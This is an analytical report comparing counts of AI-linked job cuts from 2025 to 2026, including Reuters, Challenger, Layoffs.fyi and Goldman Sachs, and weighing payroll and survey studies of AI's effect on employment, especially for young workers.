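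In the known cases, some cuts ended up larger than first reported and others smaller. SAP's 2024 program grew by up to a quarter, while Meta's layoffs fell well short of the leaked figure. It therefore makes more sense to exclude undecided plans and cuts with long schedules, as the strict count does, than to discount the whole Reuters count by a fixed percentage.

### Cutting jobs before the technology pays off

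A company can also make all the cuts it planned and then find that it still needs the work those employees did. This is more likely if it cuts jobs before it knows how well its AI tools perform, as many companies seem to do.

Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies that had annual revenue of at least $1 billion and were testing or using AI agents, intelligent automation or other autonomous technologies. About 80% reported workforce reductions, and the share was nearly the same among companies with higher returns from the technology as among those with modest or negative returns.

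Gartner's headline, that AI layoffs "do not deliver returns", is stronger than this result supports. The survey compares how many companies cut staff, so a company that cut 1% counts the same as one that cut 30%. It also leaves out companies without such technology, many of which may also have cut staff in 2025, and some reductions could have nothing to do with AI. The finding better supports the narrower reading in Fortune (2026), that companies cut jobs whether or not the technology was generating returns.

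Gartner collected the answers in the third quarter of 2025, before nearly all the cuts in the Reuters count. AI agents have improved a lot since then, so returns may look better in a new survey. Gartner also predicts that autonomous business will create more jobs than it removes by 2028 or 2029, but the firm advises companies on adopting the technology.

In customer service, where software most often takes over whole tasks, layoffs are less common than changes to the job. A separate survey of 321 service leaders by Gartner (2026) found that 31% had made frontline layoffs in response to AI or planned to by early 2027, while 85% were giving their human agents wider responsibilities. Because the 31% includes planned layoffs, the share that had already dismissed anyone was presumably lower.

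Commonwealth Bank of Australia made one of the best-known reversals. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The Finance Sector Union challenged the decision at the national workplace tribunal, saying that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized, admitted it had assessed its needs badly, and let the 45 employees keep their jobs if they wanted to.

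In early 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski conceded that too much focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting human agents again. Its total workforce still kept shrinking, mostly through attrition, from more than 5,500 at the end of 2022 to fewer than 3,000 in late 2025. Many people took the rehiring as proof that replacing staff with AI had failed, but it was small. It changed how Klarna served some customers without bringing back most of the lost jobs.

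## Why other counts give different totals

American employers announced 121,401 job cuts that they attributed to AI between January and October 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The reconstructed Reuters list covers the whole world but totals only about 96,000 for the same ten months. A worldwide count can't be smaller than a count for one country if both measure the same thing, so the two must be based on different sets of job cuts, different criteria for linking cuts to AI, or both.

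The table compares the main counts. Its last row covers the legal notices that American employers file before large layoffs. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) gets these notices from the website WARNTracker.

| Count | Region | Industries | Period | Unit | Link to AI | Latest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | World | All | Since October 2025 | Potential cuts | Company or press, no stated rule | More than 100,000 |
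| Challenger | US-based employers | All | Monthly, with AI separate since 2023 | Announced cuts | Employer's stated reason | 142,393 in January–November 2026; 214,218 since 2023 |
| Layoffs.fyi | World | Technology | AI list since 2024 | Employees laid off | Company or press | Live counter |
| TradingPlatforms | World | Technology | 2026 to early August | Layoffs in announcements and legal notices | Broad, includes a "strategic AI pivot" | More than 163,000 for any reason |
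| Goldman Sachs | Apparently the US | All | May 2023–October 2026 | Announced layoffs | Company's statement | 208,000 |
| Layoff notices | US | All | December 2026 | Workers with a layoff date | None | More than 4,000 |

### How Challenger sorts job cuts

Challenger's totals go back to 1989, and the firm has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023. The exchange operator CME Group says in its guide to the data that the monthly report counts layoff announcements and draws on figures from state labor departments. It warns that the report does not separate layoffs from attrition and leaves out jobs that companies cut in small batches over a longer time. Challenger also counts a multiyear plan at its full announced size.

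Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) assigns each job cut to one of 25 reasons, including AI, and the categories add up to the 477,033 cuts announced through July. This prevents double counting, but only one reason can be recorded when an employer gives several. A company that blames both AI and weak sales for 1,000 cuts may therefore add either 1,000 or nothing to the AI total.

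In its July report, Challenger counted a 7% cut at the payments company Visa as AI-related because Visa had cited its drive for efficiency and AI's effect on how people work. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing positions after adopting software from Datavant, a company that advertises its AI tools. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called "misleading". The report listed those 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" because the hospital had not made clear which product it was using.

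The employer, not a union or a newspaper, therefore has to make the link. Challenger is less strict about how AI led to the cut. When AI topped the list of reasons in April, the firm's chief revenue officer, Andy Challenger, said the money for those roles was going to AI whether or not AI was taking over the work, according to CME Group. His remark suggests the AI category includes cuts that pay for AI spending.

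The "possibly AI" category held 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only 12, all at Montefiore, in the first seven months of 2026. Employers who used to hint at AI now seem to name it, and Andy Challenger says company messaging has shifted from hedging to citing AI aggressively. Some of the rise in AI cuts is therefore a change of wording. The AI total through July 2026 was already more than double the 54,836 that Human Resources Director gives for all of 2025. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to both years reduces the increase to about 50%, which is still large given that the 2026 figure covers only seven months.

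AI's share of all announced job cuts has risen even faster than the number of AI cuts, from about 5% in the first 11 months of 2025 to 21% in the same months of 2026. Much of that rise comes from a drop in other cuts. Total cuts fell by 41%, and more than half of the decline was in government, after the mass federal layoffs of 2025. If employers had announced as many cuts in 2026 as in 2025, the same number of AI cuts would have made up 12% of the total.

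Challenger also publishes hiring plans, but subtracting them from announced cuts doesn't give a reliable measure of net job loss. Employers had announced 692,510 cuts and 678,188 hires through November 2026, a difference of only about 14,000. Roughly 72% of the planned hires are seasonal, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026), and a warehouse job that ends in January doesn't offset the loss of a permanent office job. Employers also fill many vacancies without announcing them, so the hiring figure misses much ordinary recruitment.

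### Why the American total is larger than the worldwide one

The next table compares Challenger's count of AI cuts with the cuts at American companies in the reconstructed Reuters list, including Kroger. Some of the Challenger figures come from subtracting one running total from another.

| Period in 2026 | Challenger's AI cuts | American companies, Reuters list |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 27,645 | 27,275 |
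| April–June | 74,098 | 9,600 |
| July–September | 18,393 | 4,800 |
| October | 1,265 | 3,570 |
| **Total** | **121,401** | **45,245** |

The gap between the Reuters and Challenger counts is largest in the second quarter. Even with the 8,000 layoffs at Meta, which Reuters did not enter as a number, the Reuters total for that quarter would be less than a quarter of Challenger's. Most of the remaining difference must come from employers that are not on the Reuters list. Coinbase, with about 700 cuts in May, is probably one of them.

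The near match in the first quarter is a coincidence. Challenger attributed about 7,600 of the 108,435 cuts it recorded in January to AI (7%), while Amazon alone announced 16,000 cuts that month. Challenger must have listed at least half of Amazon's cuts under other reasons, which fits Amazon's explanation about management layers. Kroger's 3,000 cuts are likewise more than twice Challenger's AI total for October.

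The two columns have at most about 36,000 cuts in common, after excluding the parts of Amazon's and Kroger's cuts that can't be in Challenger's AI category. Challenger therefore finds many more employers than Reuters does, but leaves out of its AI category some of the largest cuts that Reuters and other news outlets link to AI. Reuters would have a far higher worldwide total if it searched other countries as thoroughly as Challenger searches the United States.

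### What happened in November

Cuts attributed to AI rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, 28% of November's total. Challenger's announcement, as Blumenfeld presents it, confirms the overall totals of 43,994 for October and 75,321 for November. The AI figures, which Human Resources Director took from the full report, are consistent with the firm's earlier ones. July's report gives 184,538 AI cuts since 2023, including 112,713 in 2026, which leaves 71,825 for 2023 through 2025. Adding the 142,393 for January to November 2026 gives 214,218, exactly the reported total since 2023.

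Such jumps are common in this series. Employers attributed 142 cuts to AI in December 2025, 38,579 in May 2026 (CME Group) and 14,029 in June (Challenger, Gray & Christmas, *Challenger Report June 2026*). One large employer's cuts can determine whether automation appears to be surging or slowing in a given month.

In November that employer was almost certainly Procter & Gamble. On November 19 it announced a plan to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030, which also covers contractors, according to Morningstar's *P&G to Cut Up to 30% of Product-Supply Workers Amid Automation Push* (2026). An earlier company filing, cited in trend.at's *Procter & Gamble will bis 2030 durch Jobabbau 10 Mrd. sparen* (2026), lists 52,000 product-supply employees in 35 countries. The plan therefore covers between 10,400 and 15,600 jobs, or somewhat more if the 52,000 leaves out contractors.

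Challenger recorded 15,790 cuts in Ohio in November, up from 1,380 a year earlier. It lists a cut either where it will happen or at the company's head office, depending on the announcement, and it seems to have counted the worldwide plan of Procter & Gamble, which has its headquarters in Ohio, as job cuts in that state. If it entered 15,600 cuts for the company, only 190 would be left for all other Ohio employers combined. The state averaged about 1,200 cuts a month from January to July, so Challenger may have used a slightly lower number.

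The size of the AI total also suggests that it includes cuts at Procter & Gamble. Insurers and technology companies together announced 12,660 cuts in November, so even if they had attributed all of them to AI, more than 8,000 of the AI total must have come from other industries. Human Resources Director reports that Procter & Gamble named AI among its reasons for cutting jobs, and no other employer outside insurance and technology is an obvious source of that many cuts.

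The size of November's jump in AI cuts depends mostly on this four-year plan, which would make up about three quarters of the month's AI cuts if Challenger counted 15,600 jobs and half if it counted 10,400. Without the plan, November's overall total would have been lower than a year earlier instead of 6% higher, whichever figure Challenger used, but AI cuts would still have been at least four times October's. November also brought AI cuts in new industries. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, their highest monthly total on record, and Allstate cited AI as a factor in its reductions.

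News coverage can make planned cuts sound like jobs already lost. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), Inland News Today's reprint of a story from The Hill, states that American employers "shed" 75,321 jobs during the month. Few of the Procter & Gamble jobs could have been eliminated within 11 days of the announcement, and many are outside the United States.

### The technology trackers

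Layoffs.fyi and TradingPlatforms cover only technology companies, so they leave out Procter & Gamble, the insurers and the banks. Layoffs.fyi's AI page, which Lee runs, includes layoffs that a press report has linked to AI, even if the only link is that the cuts help pay for it. Amazon's layoffs could therefore qualify, although Amazon did not tie them to AI when it announced them.

That rule is so broad that the Layoffs.fyi total is a poor measure of how many people AI has replaced. But the page has a column for the source of each layoff, along with the company, the date, the number of employees laid off and their share of the workforce, so a reader who doubts an entry can check it and exclude it from the total. Challenger's monthly reports name only a few employers, so working out the Procter & Gamble figure takes a lot of inference.

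TradingPlatforms counted more than 163,000 technology layoffs worldwide from January to early August, according to IANS. That figure includes layoffs for any reason, so it isn't comparable to the Reuters count of potential cuts linked to AI. It is better compared with Challenger's count of 149,023 technology job cuts in the United States through July, which also includes cuts for any reason. The TradingPlatforms figure is only about a tenth higher, which is surprisingly little for a worldwide count.

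According to Compare the Cloud, AI drove more than half of the layoffs in the TradingPlatforms data, which would be more than 80,000. Oracle and Cognizant account for about 40,000 of the cuts that TradingPlatforms links to AI. Roughly half of its AI total could therefore depend on how it classified these two companies, and it counts a change of strategy as a link to AI.

### Goldman Sachs's 208,000

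Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, Fortune reported in December. That is about 8% more than Challenger's 193,226 for nearly the same period. Adding November, which includes the Procter & Gamble plan, brings Challenger's total since 2023 to 214,218.

The Goldman and Challenger counts may well share much of their data, since they start in the same year and both rely on what employers say. Goldman might have started with Challenger's figures and added cuts from elsewhere. The most obvious addition would be Challenger's "possibly AI" cuts from 2025 and 2026, but including them gives about 213,400, which is too high to match Goldman's total. If both counts come largely from the same announcements, their closeness is not independent evidence that about 200,000 people have lost their jobs because of AI.

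Goldman's figure averages about 5,000 layoffs a month over 42 months, but the average doesn't show how much the pace changed. In Challenger's data, 63% of the AI cuts through October 2026 came in the last ten months of that period.

### One plan in every count

Procter & Gamble's plan shows how far the rules can move a number when the facts are the same.

| Count | Jobs from the Procter & Gamble plan |
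|---|---|
| Reuters, October 6 edition | 0, because the company announced the plan in November |
| Reuters, November total | 0 if Reuters entered only the percentage, otherwise 10,400–15,600 |
| Challenger, November | Probably 13,000–15,600 |
| Layoffs.fyi and TradingPlatforms | 0, because it isn't a technology company |
| Goldman Sachs | 0, because the count ends in October |
| Layoff notices | 0 until the company schedules a large layoff at an American site |

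Each of these answers is correct. The company has announced a large reduction, it isn't a technology company, and hardly anyone has left yet. Layoff notices may never show most of the planned cuts, because much of the reduction could come from attrition over four years.

### Why the totals can't be added together

Many of the same cuts appear in several counts. Block's 4,000 job cuts are on the Reuters list, and CFi.CN's summary of Challenger's figures names Block, Snap and Atlassian as companies that cut jobs because of AI. Block's cuts would also meet the criteria used by Layoffs.fyi, TradingPlatforms and Goldman Sachs, so adding up all five counts could count those 4,000 jobs as 20,000.

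Parts of the two counts can be added together. Companies based outside the United States account for about 51,000 potential cuts on the reconstructed Reuters list from January to October 2026. Adding Challenger's 121,401 AI cuts at US-based employers gives about 172,000, with little overlap. Leaving out HSBC's undecided 20,000 lowers the total to about 152,000. The combined figure is a better worldwide estimate of announced AI-linked cuts than the Reuters count alone, but it mixes Challenger's stricter rule with Reuters' looser one and misses most smaller employers outside the United States.

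The best count depends on the question. Challenger is the best source on how often American employers blame AI for job cuts and how that changes, provided the reader checks whether one company explains a jump. Reuters is more useful for large planned cuts outside the United States, especially at banks. Layoffs.fyi is useful for looking up a particular technology company. Goldman gives a rough total since 2023, and TradingPlatforms gives a high estimate for technology that is worth checking company by company.

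The legal notices are the most direct source for the number of people about to lose their jobs, though they don't cover small layoffs and most don't mention AI. Blake's list for December has a little over 4,000 workers, compared with the 75,321 cuts employers announced in November. More than half of the workers on the list, 2,346, work for Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream in California and Maryland, and another 875 work for the cable company Comcast.

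## What the count says about employment as a whole

American employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to Carter (2026) in *Job Market*. That is about 50,500 a day, so two days of layoffs and discharges in the United States roughly equal the potential job cuts Reuters counted worldwide over more than a year.

Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, puts the October rate of layoffs and discharges at 1% of jobs, near historic lows. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026), the official American survey, gives 1.7 million layoffs and discharges for July, and Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026) gives 1.6 million for September.

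The table takes 1.6 million as a typical month.

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters count, as a share of one month of American layoffs | 100,000 ÷ 1.6 million | 6.3% |
| Cuts at American companies in the Reuters count, as a share of 13 months of American layoffs | 50,000 ÷ 20.8 million | 0.24% |
| Challenger's AI cuts in an average month of 2026, as a share of monthly layoffs | 12,140 ÷ 1.6 million | 0.8% |
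| Challenger's AI cuts in May, the highest month | 38,579 ÷ 1.6 million | 2.4% |
| Reuters count, as a share of world employment | 100,000 ÷ 3.5 billion | 0.003% |

The second row is the fairest comparison for the Reuters count because it covers the same country and period, although some of the cuts at American companies will fall abroad. The last row, about one job in 35,000, uses a rough figure for worldwide employment, but an error of a few hundred million wouldn't change the result much.

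Besides job cuts, the official layoff figures include people fired for misconduct and seasonal workers whose jobs have ended, and employers will soon refill many of those jobs. But even if only a tenth of official layoffs were permanent cuts, the share in the second row would rise only to 2.4%.

### What a list of large employers leaves out

These small shares are weak evidence about AI's overall effect, because most of the ways a job can disappear are never reported in the news. If 100,000 small businesses each decided to manage without one bookkeeper or receptionist, the loss would be about as large as the Reuters count, but none of the businesses would have announced it.

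The missing small firms may matter less for AI-linked job cuts than for job cuts in general. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Goldman Sachs' latest *AI Adoption Tracker*, which cites Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of American workplaces use AI. More than half of those with over 250 employees expect to use it within six months, while growth in adoption has slowed among those with fewer than 10.

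Contractors are also easy to miss. A bank that ends a contract for 200 software testers has not cut anyone from its own payroll. The agency that employs the testers may find them other work or let them go, and neither company has much reason to announce what happened.

Lichtenberg notes that a count of announced layoffs omits hiring freezes, requests for new staff that never become job postings, and teams that shrink through attrition. Jobs lost in these ways could easily outnumber the announced cuts. American employers hired 5.4 million people in September, a rate of 3.4%, which implies about 159 million jobs in total. If the hiring rate slipped to 3.3%, the change would be easy to overlook, but employers would hire about 159,000 fewer people in a single month, which is more than the whole Reuters count.

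The list also leaves out new jobs. In September, 5.3 million Americans left or lost their jobs, 3.4 million of them by quitting, while 5.4 million started new ones. Total employment changes by the difference between those two numbers, and a count of cuts covers only part of the first. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* argues that official data can also struggle to capture jobs that emerge from new technologies.

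### Building data centers

The clearest job creation from AI so far is in construction. Goldman estimates that construction employment exposed to data centers has risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the overall construction trend. The estimate was 212,000 when Fortune reported on the tracker in early June. The increase of 107,000 in six months is about as large as the Reuters count, though Goldman may also have revised its earlier figures.

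Goldman also estimated in June that AI was reducing employment in the industries it affects by about 11,000 jobs a month, after allowing for jobs it adds there. The construction estimate has grown by about 18,000 jobs a month since then. Together, the figures suggest that AI may have added slightly more American jobs than it removed in the second half of 2026. The difference between them is only a rough guide, because one comes from a model and the other from a comparison with a trend.

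In November, specialty trade contractors working on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs, while total American payrolls fell by 6,000. Makers of fabricated metal, computers and electronics added another 6,500. Much of the construction work will end when the buildings are finished unless companies keep starting new ones, which depends on investors' patience as much as on AI.

### Where office work is weakening

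Goldman sees AI holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Outside manufacturing, industries that use AI more have weaker payroll growth, and Goldman also finds higher unemployment where adoption is higher. The bank calls the relationship statistically significant, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. Computing and publishing firms use AI the most, at over 60%, and many technology companies were also shrinking after the pandemic hiring boom.

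Goldman has become more confident during the year that AI is affecting employment. In August it described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). By late October, a Goldman memo said they had spread to finance, telecoms and administrative services.

Irwin reports that job openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. Together, these increases exceed the national rise of 214,000, so openings in the rest of the economy must have fallen overall. Employers in finance would be unlikely to advertise so many more jobs if AI were rapidly reducing their need for people.

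But an opening is only an intention to hire, and the hiring rate did not change in October. Openings may also have become a poorer guide to hiring. The *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), from the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports 264% more job postings per hire in July than a year earlier. One month of openings is therefore too little to refute Goldman, whose claim about finance would need a longer run of data to test in any case.

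### The 1.5 million missing jobs

A much larger number than the Reuters count also came out in November 2026. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth before the pandemic.

In *1m+ missing jobs*, Irwin and Brown (2026) extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with the actual number of jobs. The trend would have led to about 33.4 million jobs, but there are 31.9 million, a shortfall of 4.5%.

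White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. That fall accounts for just under half of the shortfall against the trend. The other 800,000 or so jobs would exist if the trend had continued, but they were never created, so no list of job cuts could include them. The researchers say the missing workers aren't being laid off, but are "not being hired in the first place".

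The estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose white-collar employment would have grown half a percentage point more slowly each year after 2019 than it did before, perhaps because the population is aging. After almost seven years, the expected number of jobs would be about 32.3 million and the shortfall only about 400,000. A slightly faster trend would make the shortfall much larger than 1.5 million.

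The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of pandemic overhiring may explain part of the gap. The timing supports this, because the decline began in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when few employers could have reorganized their offices around it. AI more plausibly explains why white-collar employment hasn't recovered since.

The report's figures on entry-level jobs fit an AI explanation better. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average for 2021–2026. That share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. A general hiring slump would reduce postings at every level, but it wouldn't obviously reduce the entry-level share more in industries where AI use is widespread.

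### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records up to June 2026 from ADP, an American payroll company. The paper's main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at a time.

The researchers rank occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could help with or take over, and divide them into five groups, from least to most exposed. They then count the workers of each age in each group. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

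The headline figure of 19% comes from those two numbers. If young workers' employment in November 2022 is set to 1, it is now 0.89 in the more exposed occupations and 1.10 in the rest. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so their employment in the exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the rest, though it has fallen by only 11%. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

More experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The paper therefore reports no widespread job displacement.

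Both results can be true because the affected group is small. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The 21-point difference in growth therefore amounts to less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample (10% × 57% × 21%). Growth elsewhere can easily hide a difference that small in a national total.

The gap comes from hiring, not layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022, and that the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. If companies were replacing young staff with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have become more common. A list of job cuts would therefore mostly miss the group with the best evidence of an AI effect.

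The paper does cite a 2026 study by Hyman and colleagues that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in California whose jobs are exposed to AI.

### How strong the payroll evidence is

Fortune reports that economists at Google attributed the gap to interest rates, while other critics pointed to remote work or overhiring by technology companies. The revised paper tests these explanations by comparing the change in young workers' employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, at firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

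| What the comparison allows for | Change in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
| Exposure to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college education | −9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote work and college education together | −8.0 points |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, and accounting for remote work changes it only a little. The gap also persists without technology firms and computer occupations, so overhiring at software companies can't fully explain it.

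Controlling for education removes about half of the gap. With all three factors included, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so the data are also compatible with no gap. Young graduates may have been struggling for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so AI could itself be why they struggled. In that case, controlling for education would remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They also find a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which makes a general graduate slump a less convincing explanation.

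The declines among young workers are concentrated in occupations where AI mostly does the task, rather than those where it mostly helps a person do it. The researchers distinguished the two using data on how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Interest rates don't obviously explain this pattern, so it is probably the best evidence that AI contributed to the declines.

There are other reasons for caution. More and less exposed occupations were already moving differently before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The sample includes few firms with under 10 employees, so it shares some of the Reuters list's bias toward large employers. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that this discrepancy is mostly in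 education, health care and public administration. They call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Later ADP data show the same pattern. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that in July 2026, employment in highly exposed occupations was 0.1% higher than a year earlier, compared with 1.1% growth in the least exposed. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 1.3% overall.

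### Studies that find little change

The Yale Budget Lab looked for AI's effects in the mix of occupations across the American economy. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of people working in vulnerable occupations should fall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* presents the first results, which cover the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch, until roughly August 2025. The researchers found that the labor market was broadly stable.

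A later version reached much the same conclusion. Briefly's *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it*, a summary of a Fortune story from early 2026, reports that the mix of occupations had changed, but not fast enough to indicate a massive shift. It also reports that people from highly exposed jobs were not spending longer unemployed.

This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the method would probably miss a smaller effect. A standard way to measure change in the occupational mix is to add up the changes in every occupation's share of employment, ignoring whether they are rises or falls, and divide by two:

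*D* = ½ Σ |*s*ᵢ(now) − *s*ᵢ(before)|

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of all workers in occupation *i*, and *D* is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix. If the ADP sample were typical of the country, the shortfall of young workers would change *D* by about one percentage point at most, over more than three years. *D* doesn't change if a company hires an experienced programmer instead of a beginner.

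The Danish evidence is harder to reconcile with the American payroll data. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including marketing and IT support, about their use of AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours up to December 2024. They then compared changes in outcomes for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with changes for those that hadn't.

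Two years after ChatGPT's launch, most employers in these occupations had chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. But the tools had no measurable effect on pay or hours, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. *Large language models small labor market effects*, another summary of the research, reports that this also holds for intensive users, workplaces that invested heavily and early-career jobs. Employers did reorganize tasks and add new ones.

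### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Country | Data until | What it compares | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark | December 2024 | Chatbot adopters and others | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |
| Yale Budget Lab, first version | US | About August 2025 | Occupational mix over time | Broad stability |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US | June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap |
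| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US | US | 2026 | White-collar jobs and their earlier trend | 1.5 million missing |

The dates explain some of the disagreement. The Danish records end 18 months before the ADP data, and the gap among young Americans has widened since. But the gap had already reached 15% by July 2025 after growing steadily, so some of it must have existed at the end of 2024.

The difference in method probably matters more. If employers in general hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to do the work soon, workplaces that use AI and those that don't would cut back alike, and comparing them would show no effect. Comparing occupations would detect the cutback, but also the effect of anything else that hurt the same occupations. The Danish study is therefore better at isolating the effect of chatbots where people use them. The American study is better at detecting a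 change across a whole occupation, but it can't establish the cause.

Denmark may also differ from the United States, since its employers didn't necessarily go through the same hiring boom and slump as the American technology industry. To separate the effects of country and method, a study would need to apply both methods to both countries.

The findings on age also seem to conflict. The payroll data show harm among people in their early twenties, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that workers aged 35 and older are hurt most, and that finding a new job takes about five weeks longer. These findings describe different people. Young workers suffer when companies stop hiring, while older workers are more likely to have a job to lose. Goldman studied people who had lost jobs, and they are closer to the people on the Reuters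 list.

AI's future effect on employment may be larger than any of these studies found. AI agents improved a great deal during 2026, and employers usually need months to reorganize work around a new tool. Even the ADP paper's data end in June. Adoption is also 2.3 percentage points higher than American businesses predicted six months earlier, according to Lichtenberg. A null result from December 2024 reflects the chatbots of that time, so it should carry little weight in predictions about 2027.

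### Projections

Projections for the next decade are far larger than any count of announced cuts. *Workforce in motion*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that roughly 11 million American workers in declining occupations may have to move to new jobs. The range is 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how that affects the demand for labor.

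*Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026) equates those 11 million workers to about 7% of the workforce and attributes the potential displacement to AI. McKinsey's own description includes other automation and structural trends. The report also says the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces.

Spread over ten years, 11 million moves would be about 92,000 a month, which is nearly as many as the Reuters count but only about 6% of current monthly layoffs. The harder problem is that these workers would need a different kind of job, and McKinsey thinks only about one in seven could switch with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, sales and transportation. The Reuters list is mostly technology and banking jobs, so it is a poor guide to who would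 have to move.

Exposure figures are even larger, but they measure how many people work in occupations that AI could affect, not how many jobs are cut. *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026) cites a 2025 study by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, which found that one in four workers worldwide was in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI. That would be almost 900 million people. The study concluded that most of these jobs were more likely to change than to disappear.

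Goldman projects that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). That would be more than 14 million of about 159 million American jobs, near the top of McKinsey's range. Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until downturns, so the cuts may not come until the next recession.

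Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that the bank expects the current market, with little hiring and few layoffs, to last another year. If Briggs is right about the timing, low layoff figures in 2026 are weak evidence that AI will eliminate few jobs later. Companies may already know which jobs they could do without and be waiting for a bad quarter to cut them.
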